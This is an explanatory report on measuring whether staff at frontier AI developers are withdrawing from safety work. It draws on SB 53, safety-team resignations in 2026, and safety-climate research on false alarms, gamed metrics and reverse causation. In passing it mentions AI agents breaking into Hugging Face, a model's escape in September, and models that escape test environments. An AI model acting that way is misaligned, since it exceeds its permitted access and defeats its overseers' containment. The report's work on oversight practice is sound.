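SB 53 defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope of this definition ambiguous. Ruth, who evaluates models for sabotage, probably qualifies, but an engineer who builds training environments might not. OpenAI's Integrity Line is open to employees generally, so people the law may not cover can still use it.

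Many ordinary concerns, such as a missing transcript note, also fall outside the statute because they are far less serious than a catastrophic risk. But the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so if a developer skips an evaluation it committed to in its framework, that could be a violation that staff can report. The two OpenAI employees' concern might have qualified in the same way if the company had committed in its framework to the monitoring they found lacking.

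Monthly updates address the sense that reporting is futile better than a hotline alone, because the person who reported a concern can find out what happened. But they do not guarantee action. Executives could have met the requirement by telling the two employees every month that testing would continue as planned. The quarterly rule might have made more difference, because directors who were not involved in the schedule would have seen the concern within about three months.

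Directors will need to interpret the numbers carefully, because a quarter without reports or a year without incidents can occur by chance. From 2027, they may be able to compare their company's numbers with state data. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says the state's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised annual reports on critical safety incidents by 1 January of that year. If incidents rise across the industry while a company's internal reports stay flat, its directors should ask why.

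### Whether people withdraw before they quit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving or by staying and complaining. Loyalty keeps them there long enough to complain, and a believable threat to leave makes managers more likely to listen. But Hirschman also saw that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave if they have somewhere better to go, and the organisation then loses its most persistent critics.

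Dan Farrell, Caryl Rusbult and colleagues later added neglect to the list. Neglectful employees stay in the job, complain little and put in less effort, which is close to disengagement as defined here. The same grievance may lead one employee to resign in protest and another to stop reading transcripts.

An old theory holds that people withdraw in steps, first arriving late, then missing days and finally quitting. Joseph Rosse followed newly hired hospital employees and found some support for it in 1988. But the links are weak when many studies are pooled. In their 2000 meta-analysis, Rodger Griffeth, Peter Hom and Stefan Gaertner put the correlation with quitting at about 0.2 for absence and below 0.1 for lateness. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation, so most people who miss work are not about to quit. Some may even stay in a bad job because taking a day off makes it bearable.

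Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell offered a different account in 1994. In their model, many people leave because of a particular event, such as a job offer, a merger or a decision they cannot accept, and may have been content until it happened. Such a person could work carefully until her last week, so her manager should not assume from her resignation that her work had declined.

Lateness is a weak sign of withdrawal at an AI company where people choose their hours. The nearest equivalent would be a series of lapses in safety work, such as shorter notes and slower answers to alerts, followed by a resignation. A developer could check whether staff who resigned had shown such lapses more often than colleagues who stayed. No developer appears to have published this comparison.

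### What the departures of 2026 reveal

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught in a race to be first.

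His complaint is therefore about Anthropic's strategy. A company could carry out every evaluation on time and still be racing, so his resignation is poor evidence that colleagues there were skipping checks. His remark about OpenAI is more relevant, but it concerns beliefs, and he described no missed steps in the passages Nolan quotes.

David Robinson was better placed to observe safety practice. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that as the company sprints between launches "it is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

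Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his explanation at more length. Robinson thinks that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence tend to assume they can solve problems as they arise. This resembles normalisation of deviance, but he faults the culture, and optimistic people can work very hard. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he also argues that releasing systems and then strengthening their safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable. Even perfectly diligent staff could not prevent such failures.

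OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is an example, but it does not show how much care OpenAI takes between launches, which was Robinson's point. Judging that would require evidence such as how long evaluators had for each model and how often they ran out of time.

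Resignations that the press groups together can have little in common. In February, Tech Brew (2026) covered two in the same week. Mrinank Sharma, who planned to study poetry, left Anthropic saying he constantly felt pressure to set aside what matters most. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would weaken the company's promises to its users. A manager would learn very little about evaluations by counting both as safety resignations.

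The number of public resignations also depends on what departing staff are free to say. Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* reports that OpenAI used to make departing staff choose between signing a broad promise not to criticise the company and losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms after they became public in 2024. Quiet departures before then are weak evidence that staff were content, and some of the increase in public resignations since may reflect greater freedom to speak.

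### A team that OpenAI says it did not close

The Financial Times reported in August that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the accounts agree that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says that its research leaders in these areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The accounts disagree on whether a Preparedness team still exists.

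Who does the work matters more for safety practice than the name. Having biology specialists run the biological evaluations could improve them. But risks that span several subjects may receive less attention if each owner assumes somebody else is considering them. Constantin argued that no single team now considers all the risks together, although Jain's office may do so. OpenAI could settle this by showing who combines the evaluations before a release and whether that person can delay it.

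ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists several senior people who had left around the same time. They include the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam, but also the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer. A company should compare safety departures with those in the rest of the company before treating them as a warning. If 15% of the safety staff leave in a year when 15% of all staff leave, safety work may have no special problem, though the company still has to replace the people who left.

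Dismissals need separate treatment. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who, it says, broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. The dismissals may have been entirely justified, but the researchers' former colleagues might still become more cautious about what they write down or whom they tell, particularly if they do not know exactly what the three did.

### The people who stay

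Suppose Ruth spends ten hours a week reading transcripts and each of her four colleagues spends four, for a total of 26 hours. If Ruth resigns because she thinks the company is careless, the team loses 10 of those hours, or 38%. The models then get much less scrutiny, even though none of the remaining four has become disengaged. Her replacement may also take months to learn what an odd transcript looks like.

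Departures can affect colleagues' attitudes too. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier wave of departures at OpenAI. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from around 30 to about 16, and he described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on its risks. Later that year, Rosie Campbell also resigned, citing a change in culture since key colleagues had left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. These accounts suggest that one departure can contribute to another, but they come from people who left, and those who stayed may have seen things differently.

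David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter reported in 1986 that quitting at fast-food restaurants tended to cluster among employees who had similar positions in the network of who talked to whom. But a year earlier, they had found that restaurant employees whose friends quit became more satisfied and committed if they stayed themselves. Perhaps the unhappy friends had been lowering their morale, or the stayers had to find reasons for staying. Neither explanation would be reassuring at an AI developer, where a team could become more content because its critics had gone.

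Coxon's resignation prompted some colleagues to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that staff there believe AI could kill everyone and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried. Both still worked at Anthropic when they wrote this, so it is hard to call them withdrawn. If the company treats them well, others may find it easier to speak.

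In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. The signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Signing with so many others is safer than writing to an executive alone, so the letter probably attracted people who would never have done that. Signing also takes only a minute, and someone who signs may still approve a review without reading it. Those who did not sign may have been afraid, or they may have disagreed with the proposal while doing excellent safety work. A company would therefore learn little from the list of names about which of its teams are withdrawing. If it treated the signatories as disloyal, it could silence some of the people most likely to tell it about the next problem.

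## How well the signs predict later failures

A company that looks for signs of withdrawal usually wants to know whether a team is cutting back on safety practice now and whether something will go wrong later. A sign that detects cutbacks well can still be poor at predicting failures. Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts a later outcome. Researchers have studied it most for safety climate surveys, mainly in workplaces where a failure means an injured worker. They have studied reading times, waivers and resignations much less, and no AI developer appears to have published a test of any of these signs.

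### Climate, behaviour and accidents

In *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (2006), Sharon Clarke combined the results of roughly 30 studies. Workers who rated their safety climate higher also behaved more safely, with correlations (on a scale from −1 to 1) of about 0.4 for compliance and 0.5 for participation. The correlation with accidents was only −0.22 and was not statistically significant. But the link with accidents held across workplaces in the studies that counted accidents after the survey, as a test of prediction requires.

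*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies and separated one person's view of the safety climate from the view a group shares. It corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement, so they are slightly higher than a company would see in its own data.

| Correlation of safety climate with | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Safety behaviour | 0.49 (31 samples, 15,327 people) | 0.51 (10 samples, 598 groups) |
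| Accidents and injuries | −0.14 (27 samples, 27,639 people) | −0.39 (13 samples, 421 groups) |

Measures of groups predict accidents better than measures of individuals. Christian and colleagues suggest that people who agree about their workplace are probably responding to something real in it. Luck also matters less for groups, because even a very careless person may go years without an accident, while a department's yearly total is steadier.

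For groups, safety climate correlated more strongly with participation (0.59) than with compliance (0.40). This fits the idea that voluntary effort suffers first when people think the organisation has stopped caring, but the margins of error overlap and the figures don't measure timing. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed people over time.

Safe behaviour itself correlated only weakly with accidents, at −0.31 for overall measures of behaviour, −0.14 for compliance and −0.15 for participation. So even if Ruth's company could measure exactly how carefully each person follows the rules, it would probably still predict failures poorly, because failures also depend on equipment, other people's mistakes and chance.

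A more recent study, *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (Geczik, Lee and colleagues, 2024), shows that the link with injuries can be fragile. It used two surveys of US fire departments. The first, from 2017 and 2018, covered 22,719 people in 275 departments. For each extra point a department scored for supervisors' support for safety, on a 100-point scale, its members had 5% lower odds of reporting an injury in the past year. Each extra point for management's commitment to safety was linked to 2% lower odds. In the second survey, of 16,882 people in 170 other departments that volunteered to take part, the link with supervisor support almost disappeared. A clear link with management commitment appeared only in the 25 volunteer fire departments, where 34 people reported an injury.

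The first survey's result for management commitment also disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a department used career or volunteer firefighters. Volunteers rated their management more highly and were about half as likely to report an injury (8.8% against 17.5%), perhaps in part because their departments answer fewer calls. An AI developer could be misled in the same way if it compared a team that tests coding agents with one that maintains documentation. The documentation team may have a happier climate and fewer incidents simply because its work is less dangerous.

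### Picking out one team

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. That share is about 15% for −0.39 and 2% for −0.14.

Suppose Ruth's company ranks its 200 teams by climate score and, a year later, by safety failures. If the correlation is −0.39 and both measures follow a bell curve, about 5 of the 20 teams with the lowest climate scores will be among the 20 with the most failures. With a correlation of −0.14, about 3 would be. Choosing 20 teams at random would find about 2. The survey is therefore better than guessing, but even at the stronger correlation, its list of 20 would include about 15 teams that aren't among the worst 20 and miss about 15 that are.

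The firefighters' results look just as modest for a single department. In the first survey, departments typically differed by about four points in supervisor support. Four extra points would lower the share of people injured in a year from about 17% to about 14%. In a department of 50 people, that is one or two fewer injuries, while chance alone typically moves the total by two or three. Geczik and colleagues could detect the difference because they had thousands of respondents, but a fire chief with one department could not.

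### Why the published links may be too strong

Often the same person answers the climate questions and reports the accidents. Someone who resents her employer may give gloomy answers to both, which would make the link look stronger than it is. For example, Aghaei, Askaripoor and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing hospital safety*, surveyed 343 staff at four Iranian hospitals and asked the same people whether they had had an accident at work in the past 12 months. Climate correlated with accidents at −0.18. In the researchers' statistical model, safety performance had a much stronger effect on accidents, at −0.41. But the two scales that make up safety performance, compliance and participation, correlated with accidents at only −0.12 and 0.05, so the −0.41 deserves caution.

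Christian and colleagues checked whether correlations were inflated when the same people supplied both measures, and did not find that they were. Among groups, the correlation between climate and accidents was −0.42 when researchers took the accidents from medical or official records, and −0.21 when workers reported them, although only two samples used workers' reports. Workers may leave accidents out, which would weaken the correlation. These results are reassuring about accidents but much less so about behaviour, because in 30 of the 31 samples of individuals, people described their own safe behaviour, and a person who wants to look good will give flattering answers on both questionnaires.

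A survey in May that asks about the past 12 months counts accidents that happened before anyone gave a climate score. The score cannot have forecast those accidents, and they may have lowered it. Geczik and colleagues also expect that some firefighters forgot minor injuries, which would instead make the link between climate scores and injuries look weaker than it is.

The published studies may also be unrepresentative, because researchers and journals tend to prefer clear results. Christian and colleagues included only published, peer-reviewed articles. Their 13 group samples for accidents averaged 32 groups each, and with 32 groups a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. If studies that fell short went unpublished, the published ones would overstate the link. Nobody knows how many unpublished studies exist, but if they covered another 421 groups and found no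 correlation, including them would cut the average from −0.39 to about −0.20.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a much better sign than a climate score would raise many false alarms, because most teams are not withdrawing. Suppose that 20 of the company's 200 teams are withdrawing, and that the company uses a sign, perhaps a sharp fall in written review comments, that catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. Both rates are invented and probably optimistic. The company would correctly flag 14 teams and wrongly flag 27.

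The sign flags 14 of the 20 withdrawing teams (70%) and 27 of the other 180 (15%). Of these 41 flags, 14 (34%) are correct, so a flag raises the probability of withdrawal from 10% to 34%. But a director who treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse about two teams for each one correctly accused, and six withdrawing teams would have no flag.

A flag justifies talking to the team, but it is far too little evidence to conclude that the team is withdrawing from safety practice. If Ruth's team is flagged, her manager might ask what has changed since the spring, look at a few recent reviews and check whether the transcript viewer works. The manager should expect to find an innocent explanation most of the time.

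The company can do better by adding a second sign, such as the share of planted faults that a team misses. Suppose this sign has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, both among withdrawing teams and among the others. Within each group, a flag from one sign then doesn't change the chance of a flag from the other. The company can choose to act only when both signs appear, or when either one does.

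| | First sign only | Both signs | Either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams flagged | 41 | 14 | 68 |
| Of these, withdrawing | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| Share of flags that are right | 34% | 71% | 27% |
| Withdrawing teams missed | 6 | 10 | 2 |

Requiring both signs makes a flag much more reliable but misses half of the withdrawing teams. Accepting either sign misses almost none of them but raises 50 false alarms. The better rule depends on what the company does after a flag. If it only holds a friendly half-hour conversation, either sign could be enough, because the conversation does little harm to a team that didn't need it. Before the company reassigns a team's work, it should have both signs and an explanation from the team.

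Real signs are seldom independent. A product launch can shorten review comments and delay evaluations in the same week. If shared causes like this made the second sign also flag half of the 27 teams that the first had flagged wrongly, only about 42% of the double flags would be correct, instead of 71%. It is therefore better to combine signs that go wrong for different reasons, such as a survey and a planted fault, than two counts from the same review software.

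The figures also depend on how common withdrawal is. If only 4 of the 200 teams were withdrawing, the first sign would produce about 32 flags, of which about 3 would be correct. No AI developer knows how many of its own teams are withdrawing, so none can tell how reliable a flag is until it has followed some up.

### A survey five weeks before a disaster

In March 2010, the drilling company Transocean had Lloyd's Register, a British company that inspects ships and rigs, review its safety management and culture. Lloyd's Register surveyed and interviewed hundreds of employees onshore and on four rigs, including the Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, which it visited from 12 to 16 March. On 20 April the well beneath that rig blew out. The explosion killed 11 people and caused one of the largest oil spills in history.

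According to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the reviewers considered the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". But 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% thought there were not always enough people to do the work safely. The reviewers also warned that front-line crews probably believed they knew all the hazards when they did not.

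That warning came closest to what happened. On the day of the blowout, the rig crew and supervisors from BP, which owned and designed the well, ran a pressure test to check that it was sealed. The results indicated that it was not, but the men talked themselves into accepting them. The review covered how Transocean's people managed safety in general and did not identify this test as a weak point. It also did not cover the decisions of BP or of Halliburton, which supplied the cement that failed.

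To know whether the 46% was a warning of a blowout, Transocean would have needed the same figure from many rigs that never had one. An executive who used the review to find the most dangerous rig might well have picked a different one, because the overall assessment was so favourable. But the review did give Transocean good reasons, five weeks before the blowout, to ask why people were afraid to report problems and which hazards it might not know about.

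Injury figures were even more misleading. On the day of the explosion, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss a day's work. The following spring, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, citing its low rate of recordable incidents. It paid executives part of their safety bonuses, which they donated after a public outcry.

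### When a measure becomes a target

Lloyd's Register also found that many workers on the Deepwater Horizon entered fake data in Transocean's system for recording safety observations, the New York Times reported in July 2010. The reviewers concluded that this had distorted the company's view of safety on the rig. The system was meant to make people notice hazards, but staff had also come to need to be seen using it.

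Bonuses tied to safety figures make those figures less reliable. In the mid-2000s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, paid its contractor, the Shaw Group, bonuses for low injury rates at its nuclear plants. According to the US Department of Justice, Shaw's safety manager, Walter Cardin, omitted or misclassified more than 80 injuries, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias. Shaw collected over $2.5 million in bonuses and later repaid twice that amount. In 2013 a court sentenced Cardin to six and a half years in prison.

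Most distortion involves no crime. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2016) cites a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported. Workers stay quiet because they fear discipline or don't want to lose a reward for a clean record. If a whole crew loses its bonus when one member reports a sprained wrist, the rest of the crew has a reason to keep quiet too.

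An AI developer's measures would be at least as easy to manipulate. If Ruth's lead has to show that the team comments on 80% of code changes, people can write "looks good" on each one. If the company sets a minimum reading time, they can leave a transcript open without reading it.

The sign's earlier track record then no longer applies. In the example with 200 teams, if half of the withdrawing teams that the sign used to catch learned to avoid it, the company would get 34 flags instead of 41. That would look like progress, but only 7 of the flags would be right. A company can slow this loss of accuracy by keeping the measure out of pay and promotion decisions and using it mainly to decide where to look. It can also occasionally compare the measure with one that staff can't easily influence, such as an independent re-examination of finished work. If comments per review double but the re-examination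 finds as many missed faults as before, the number of comments probably no longer shows how carefully staff are reviewing.

### The objection that culture is not an instrument

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection to this kind of measurement in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into two classes.) They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for treating culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, a safety culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. It affects which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but it doesn't carry out those actions. A company that uses a culture survey as a safety feature has therefore misunderstood what it is measuring, and may become more dangerous if it believes the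 survey has dealt with the problem.

Letting staff raise concerns is not enough. Experiments on team decisions have found that appointing a devil's advocate has little effect when everyone knows the dissent is only a role. Engineers warned NASA against launching Challenger in the cold, but NASA launched anyway. These examples suggest that an organisation also needs to agree beforehand which kinds of concern will settle a decision. A company could therefore get an excellent climate score because its staff speak freely, even if its executives launch despite their concerns.

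Much of this is persuasive, and it fits what happened to the two OpenAI employees whose warnings executives turned down. However, Kroll and colleagues argue mainly from disasters, which makes it hard to tell which features of an organisation lead to one. They also write that the preconditions for disaster, such as constant rushing and an aversion to bad news, are widespread in the information technology sector. If so, a company can't use those features to decide which of its teams needs attention first, because nearly all of them would show them.

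A partial measure can still be useful if people treat it as a reason to ask questions. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) reports a statistical link between safety climate scores and safety behaviour, but concludes that the path from climate through behaviour to accidents is less clear-cut than researchers commonly assume. It still recommends climate surveys as a way to find out how employees think safety works in practice.

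Kroll and colleagues describe a measure that works. Engineers who keep large online services running often use an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure that a service may have in a given period. Once the service has used up its budget, the company delays new features, and managers who override the rule have to justify it afterwards. The rule works because leaders committed to it before they knew which launch it would delay. An AI developer could do the same by deciding in advance how it will respond to a flag. It might promise, for instance, that someone from outside the team will re-examine ten recent evaluations within two weeks, and that a release will wait if the re-examination finds serious faults.

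### What carries over to AI developers

The arithmetic of false alarms applies in any industry. Measures that people have a reason to manipulate almost certainly become less reliable in any industry too, because the effect depends on incentives. A view shared by a whole team also seems likely to be more informative than one person's answers, although a team of five that reorganises every few months may not have time to form a shared view.

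The sizes of the correlations are the least likely to carry over to AI developers. Factory workers and firefighters have accidents often enough for researchers to count, and each accident can usually be attributed to one team. Serious failures at AI developers are rare and can involve many teams. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face followed decisions by an evaluation team, on-call staff and incident leaders, so it would be hard to attribute to any one of them. The hazard also changes faster at AI developers. If a new model is much better at escaping its test environment, a team may become more careful and still have more incidents than last year.

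Research on process safety may be a closer match for AI development than research on injuries. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which, like the failure of an AI model, can harm people far from whoever made the mistake. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne (2010) studied a large sample of chemical processing workers and argued that process safety climate should be both a leading and a lagging indicator of incidents.

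An AI developer could also test the signs itself, against an outcome more common than serious incidents. It could survey its teams in January, plant faults in their evaluations from February to June, and check whether the teams with the lowest survey scores missed the most faults. If the true correlation between scores and missed faults were −0.39, about 50 teams would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were −0.14, the developer would need about 400 teams, which is probably more than any AI developer has working on evaluations.

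## When the cause runs the other way

If the teams with the lowest survey scores in January miss the most planted faults by June, an AI developer will know that low scores can warn of missed faults, but not whether disengagement caused the misses. A team may have scored low because it had already missed faults in the autumn, and whatever caused those misses may still be causing new ones. In reverse causation, the supposed outcome produces the supposed cause, as when incidents lower survey scores.

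No AI developer appears to have published data that could establish which way the cause runs. The examples below from AI companies are therefore illustrations, and the measurements come from chemical plants, hospitals and building sites.

### Other reasons for the same pattern

Incidents can lower morale. Suppose OpenAI had surveyed its staff in August 2026, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The teams involved would probably have given gloomier answers than in May. An analyst who compared those answers with the year's incidents might mistake the low morale for a cause of the break-in.

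Incidents can also make people more careful, as the July break-in may have done for the OpenAI staff who responded to the September escape. If that happens often, the teams with the worst records will show the most effort, and a company could wrongly conclude that effort does not help. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* that an incident's effect depends on how managers respond. They expect safety climate scores to fall further if managers dismiss an event that staff consider serious, and they argue that a good response can limit the drop.

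Management may also have neglected safety before staff did. When OpenAI's executives turned down two employees' warnings about monitoring, they left the tests poorly monitored whatever other staff did. They may also have convinced some staff that raising concerns was pointless. There is no evidence that those people then stopped checking their work carefully, but if they had, the same management decision would have contributed to both their disengagement and a serious incident. It can be hard to tell which came first, because executives who hear few concerns may also spend less on monitoring. Dated records help with this. If executives shorten the evaluation schedule in March and the notes get thinner in April, management probably moved first.

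A third factor, such as a launch deadline, may also cause both the thin notes and the incidents. Suppose Ruth's team checks two versions of a model in a normal month and eight in the month before a launch, so she reads fewer transcripts for each version and her notes are thinner. Suppose also that each version has a 2% chance of causing an incident, whether or not she reads anything. The expected number of incidents rises from 0.04 in a normal month to 0.16 in the month with thin notes, even though fuller notes would prevent none. Counting incidents per version would reveal this, unless the deadline also makes each version more dangerous.

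Anthropic's backlog of training environments in spring 2026 may be a real case, because it could explain both the flaws that got through and the flags that reviewers wrongly dismissed. Checking this would take weekly figures on workload, dismissals and flaws, which Anthropic has not published.

### What happens when researchers check the order

Most studies of safety climate compare survey results with incidents that happened before the survey. Payne and colleagues suggest this is because past records are available immediately, whereas researchers have to wait for future incidents. Many of these studies treat the earlier incidents as a result of the climate measured afterward.

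For example, Lyu, Hon and colleagues (2018), in *Relationships among Safety Climate, Safety Behavior, and Safety Outcomes*, surveyed 289 Nepalese and Pakistani construction workers in Hong Kong. Workers rated their safety climate and behaviour, and reported their near misses and injuries over the previous 12 months. In the model, climate affects behaviour and behaviour affects injuries, although the injuries had happened up to a year before the survey. Aghaei and colleagues did much the same with hospital staff and found that their model fitted the data well. But a good fit doesn't show which way the cause runs, because when climate, behaviour and accidents are measured only once, a chain from climate through behaviour to accidents fits exactly as well as the same chain in reverse.

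Beus and colleagues addressed this in a 2010 meta-analysis by sorting studies by whether the injuries came before or after the survey. Past injuries correlated with safety climate at −0.29 (10 samples, 251 groups), and climate correlated with later injuries at −0.24 (11 samples, 448 groups). The researchers call the difference very small, and the margins of error overlap. They could not make the same comparison for individuals because they found only one study, of 49 workers, that counted injuries after the survey.

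Even that small difference may come from the questionnaires. Some climate surveys ask how dangerous the job is, which depends on the work as well as on how the organisation treats safety. In the group studies of past injuries, an average of 28% of the survey items measured something other than climate, compared with 4% in the studies of later injuries. Surveys with more of these items had stronger links with past injuries. People in dangerous jobs get hurt more often and also report that their jobs are dangerous, so the surveys may have partly measured the hazard.

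One part of climate, how committed staff think management is to safety, showed the opposite order. It correlated more strongly with later injuries (−0.30) than with earlier ones (−0.22). That fits with neglect by management coming first, but the evidence is weak because it comes from 10 samples in one direction and 6 in the other, and the margins of error again overlap.

Neal and Griffin took a better approach in a 2006 study of staff at an Australian hospital. They surveyed staff in the second and fourth years of a five-year period and had accident counts for every year, so they could see what came before a change. Members of work groups with a better climate later became more motivated to work safely. More motivated people later reported safer behaviour, and groups whose behaviour improved later had fewer accidents. According to Lyu and colleagues, motivation affected later participation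 but not compliance, which partly supports the idea that voluntary effort changes first.

Neal and Griffin found no direct link between accidents and later climate, which is evidence against the idea that incidents lower climate scores. However, Bergman and colleagues point out that the direct link from climate to later accidents was inconsistent. Climate in the second year correlated with accidents in the fifth year but not in the third or fourth, and it is hard to see why a good climate would take three years to work. Neal and Griffin's study therefore supports the individual steps from climate to accidents better than it supports the whole chain.

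### How soon a survey goes out of date

Surveys two years apart could miss an effect that lasts only a few months. Bergman and colleagues examined how long a survey remains informative, using 7,467 responses to a survey that a chemical manufacturer ran once, in 2007, at 42 sites in 12 countries. They compared each site's average score with its incident rates before and after the survey, over periods that lengthened a month at a time to about two years. They adjusted for differences between sites, including how hazardous the chemical process was.

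Serious incidents here include broken bones, cuts that need stitches, and damage of $10,000 to $150,000. Minor ones need only first aid or cause less damage. Disasters were too rare to analyse. The table shows the proportion of variation between sites that the climate score and the incident rate shared after the adjustments.

| Period counted | Serious, after the survey | Serious, before the survey | Minor, after the survey | Minor, before the survey |
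|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.8% | 5.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 3 months | 5.3% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 12 months | 0.4% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| 23 months | 1.0% | 8.0% | 5.2% | 10.3% |

The survey best predicted serious incidents in the following month and was of little use over a year. Bergman and colleagues conclude that it stops predicting them after three months, and recommend repeating such surveys at least quarterly. They suggest that sites may have responded to serious incidents by fixing the causes, which would make the old score irrelevant. Minor incidents may have prompted fewer changes, so the score stayed relevant for longer.

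The three-month limit is uncertain. Because they had only 42 sites, the researchers did not rely on tests of statistical significance, and instead interpreted any result in which the survey accounted for at least 1% of the variation in serious incidents. But given the number of other factors in their calculation, a survey filled with random numbers would have accounted for about 2% on average. The share fell from 5.3% over three months to 1.9% over four, and that drop could easily be chance. The 10.8% in the first month is harder to dismiss, although it is the highest of the 96 figures the researchers calculated for incidents after the survey.

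The results do not consistently favour one direction. Over one month, the climate score was more strongly linked to the serious incidents that followed than to those that came before, but over 23 months the reverse was true. Near misses barely correlated with climate in either direction once the researchers accounted for other incidents, perhaps because sites had some freedom in what they recorded as a near miss.

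Bergman and colleagues also expect survey results to go out of date faster in organisations where more happens each month. If they are right, an AI developer that surveys staff in January should not assume the scores still apply after a launch in March.

### Using earlier values of both measures

The cross-lagged model is a common way to test direction. Researchers measure climate and failures in the same teams at least twice, then predict each measure from the earlier values of both:

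climate next period = a × climate now + b × failures now + error

failures next period = c × failures now + d × climate now + error

If failures worsen climate, b will be negative, and if a better climate prevents failures, d will be negative. Holding the earlier value of the outcome constant matters because teams that have many failures in one period tend to have many in the next.

Take an example in which the cause runs entirely from failures to climate, with a = 0.5, b = −0.4, c = 0.6 and d = 0. Both measures are standardised, meaning that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of each other and of everything earlier. If the correlation between climate and failures in the same period, r, stays constant from one period to the next, then

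r = 0.6 × (0.5r − 0.4) = 0.3r − 0.24

so r = −0.24 ÷ 0.7, or about −0.34. Climate also correlates with failures one period later, at 0.6 × −0.34, or about −0.21.

A company with 200 teams would have a better than 80% chance of finding that −0.21 statistically significant. Even if it surveyed the teams before counting the failures, as good practice requires, it would be wrong to conclude that a poor climate caused the failures. Teams with many failures now have a poor climate now and tend to have many failures later. Among teams with the same number of failures now, climate has no link with later failures, so the cross-lagged model correctly estimates d as zero.

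Bergman and colleagues did not hold earlier incidents constant when they predicted later ones. Their published correlations allow a rough check for minor incidents, without the other adjustments. Climate correlated at −0.23 with the rate in the year before the survey and at −0.21 with the rate in the year after, and the two years' rates correlated with each other at 0.90. Holding the earlier year constant, the effect of climate on the later year is

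(−0.21 − 0.90 × −0.23) ÷ (1 − 0.23²)

which is very close to zero. Sites that had many minor incidents before the survey went on having many, and the climate score added almost nothing to that forecast. The result for serious incidents in the first month could still reflect a real effect of climate, because these correlations cover whole years.

### Teams that are always different

The cross-lagged model also gives misleading results when some people or groups differ permanently from others, as Ellen Hamaker, Rebecca Kuiper and Raoul Grasman show in *A Critique of the Cross-Lagged Panel Model* (2015).

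Suppose half of the variation between teams in both climate and failures comes from how dangerous each team's work is, which never changes. The other half is chance. Dangerous work lowers climate and increases failures, but climate and failures have no effect on each other. They then correlate at −0.5, whether the company measures them in the same period or in different ones, and failures correlate with later failures at 0.5. The cross-lagged model would estimate the effect of climate on later failures as

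(−0.5 − 0.5 × −0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) = −0.33

The model would also estimate an effect of −0.33 in the other direction, although both true effects are zero. The estimates are wrong because one period's failures are only a rough guide to how dangerous a team's work is. The climate score provides more information about the danger, so the model's estimate for climate includes some of the danger's effect.

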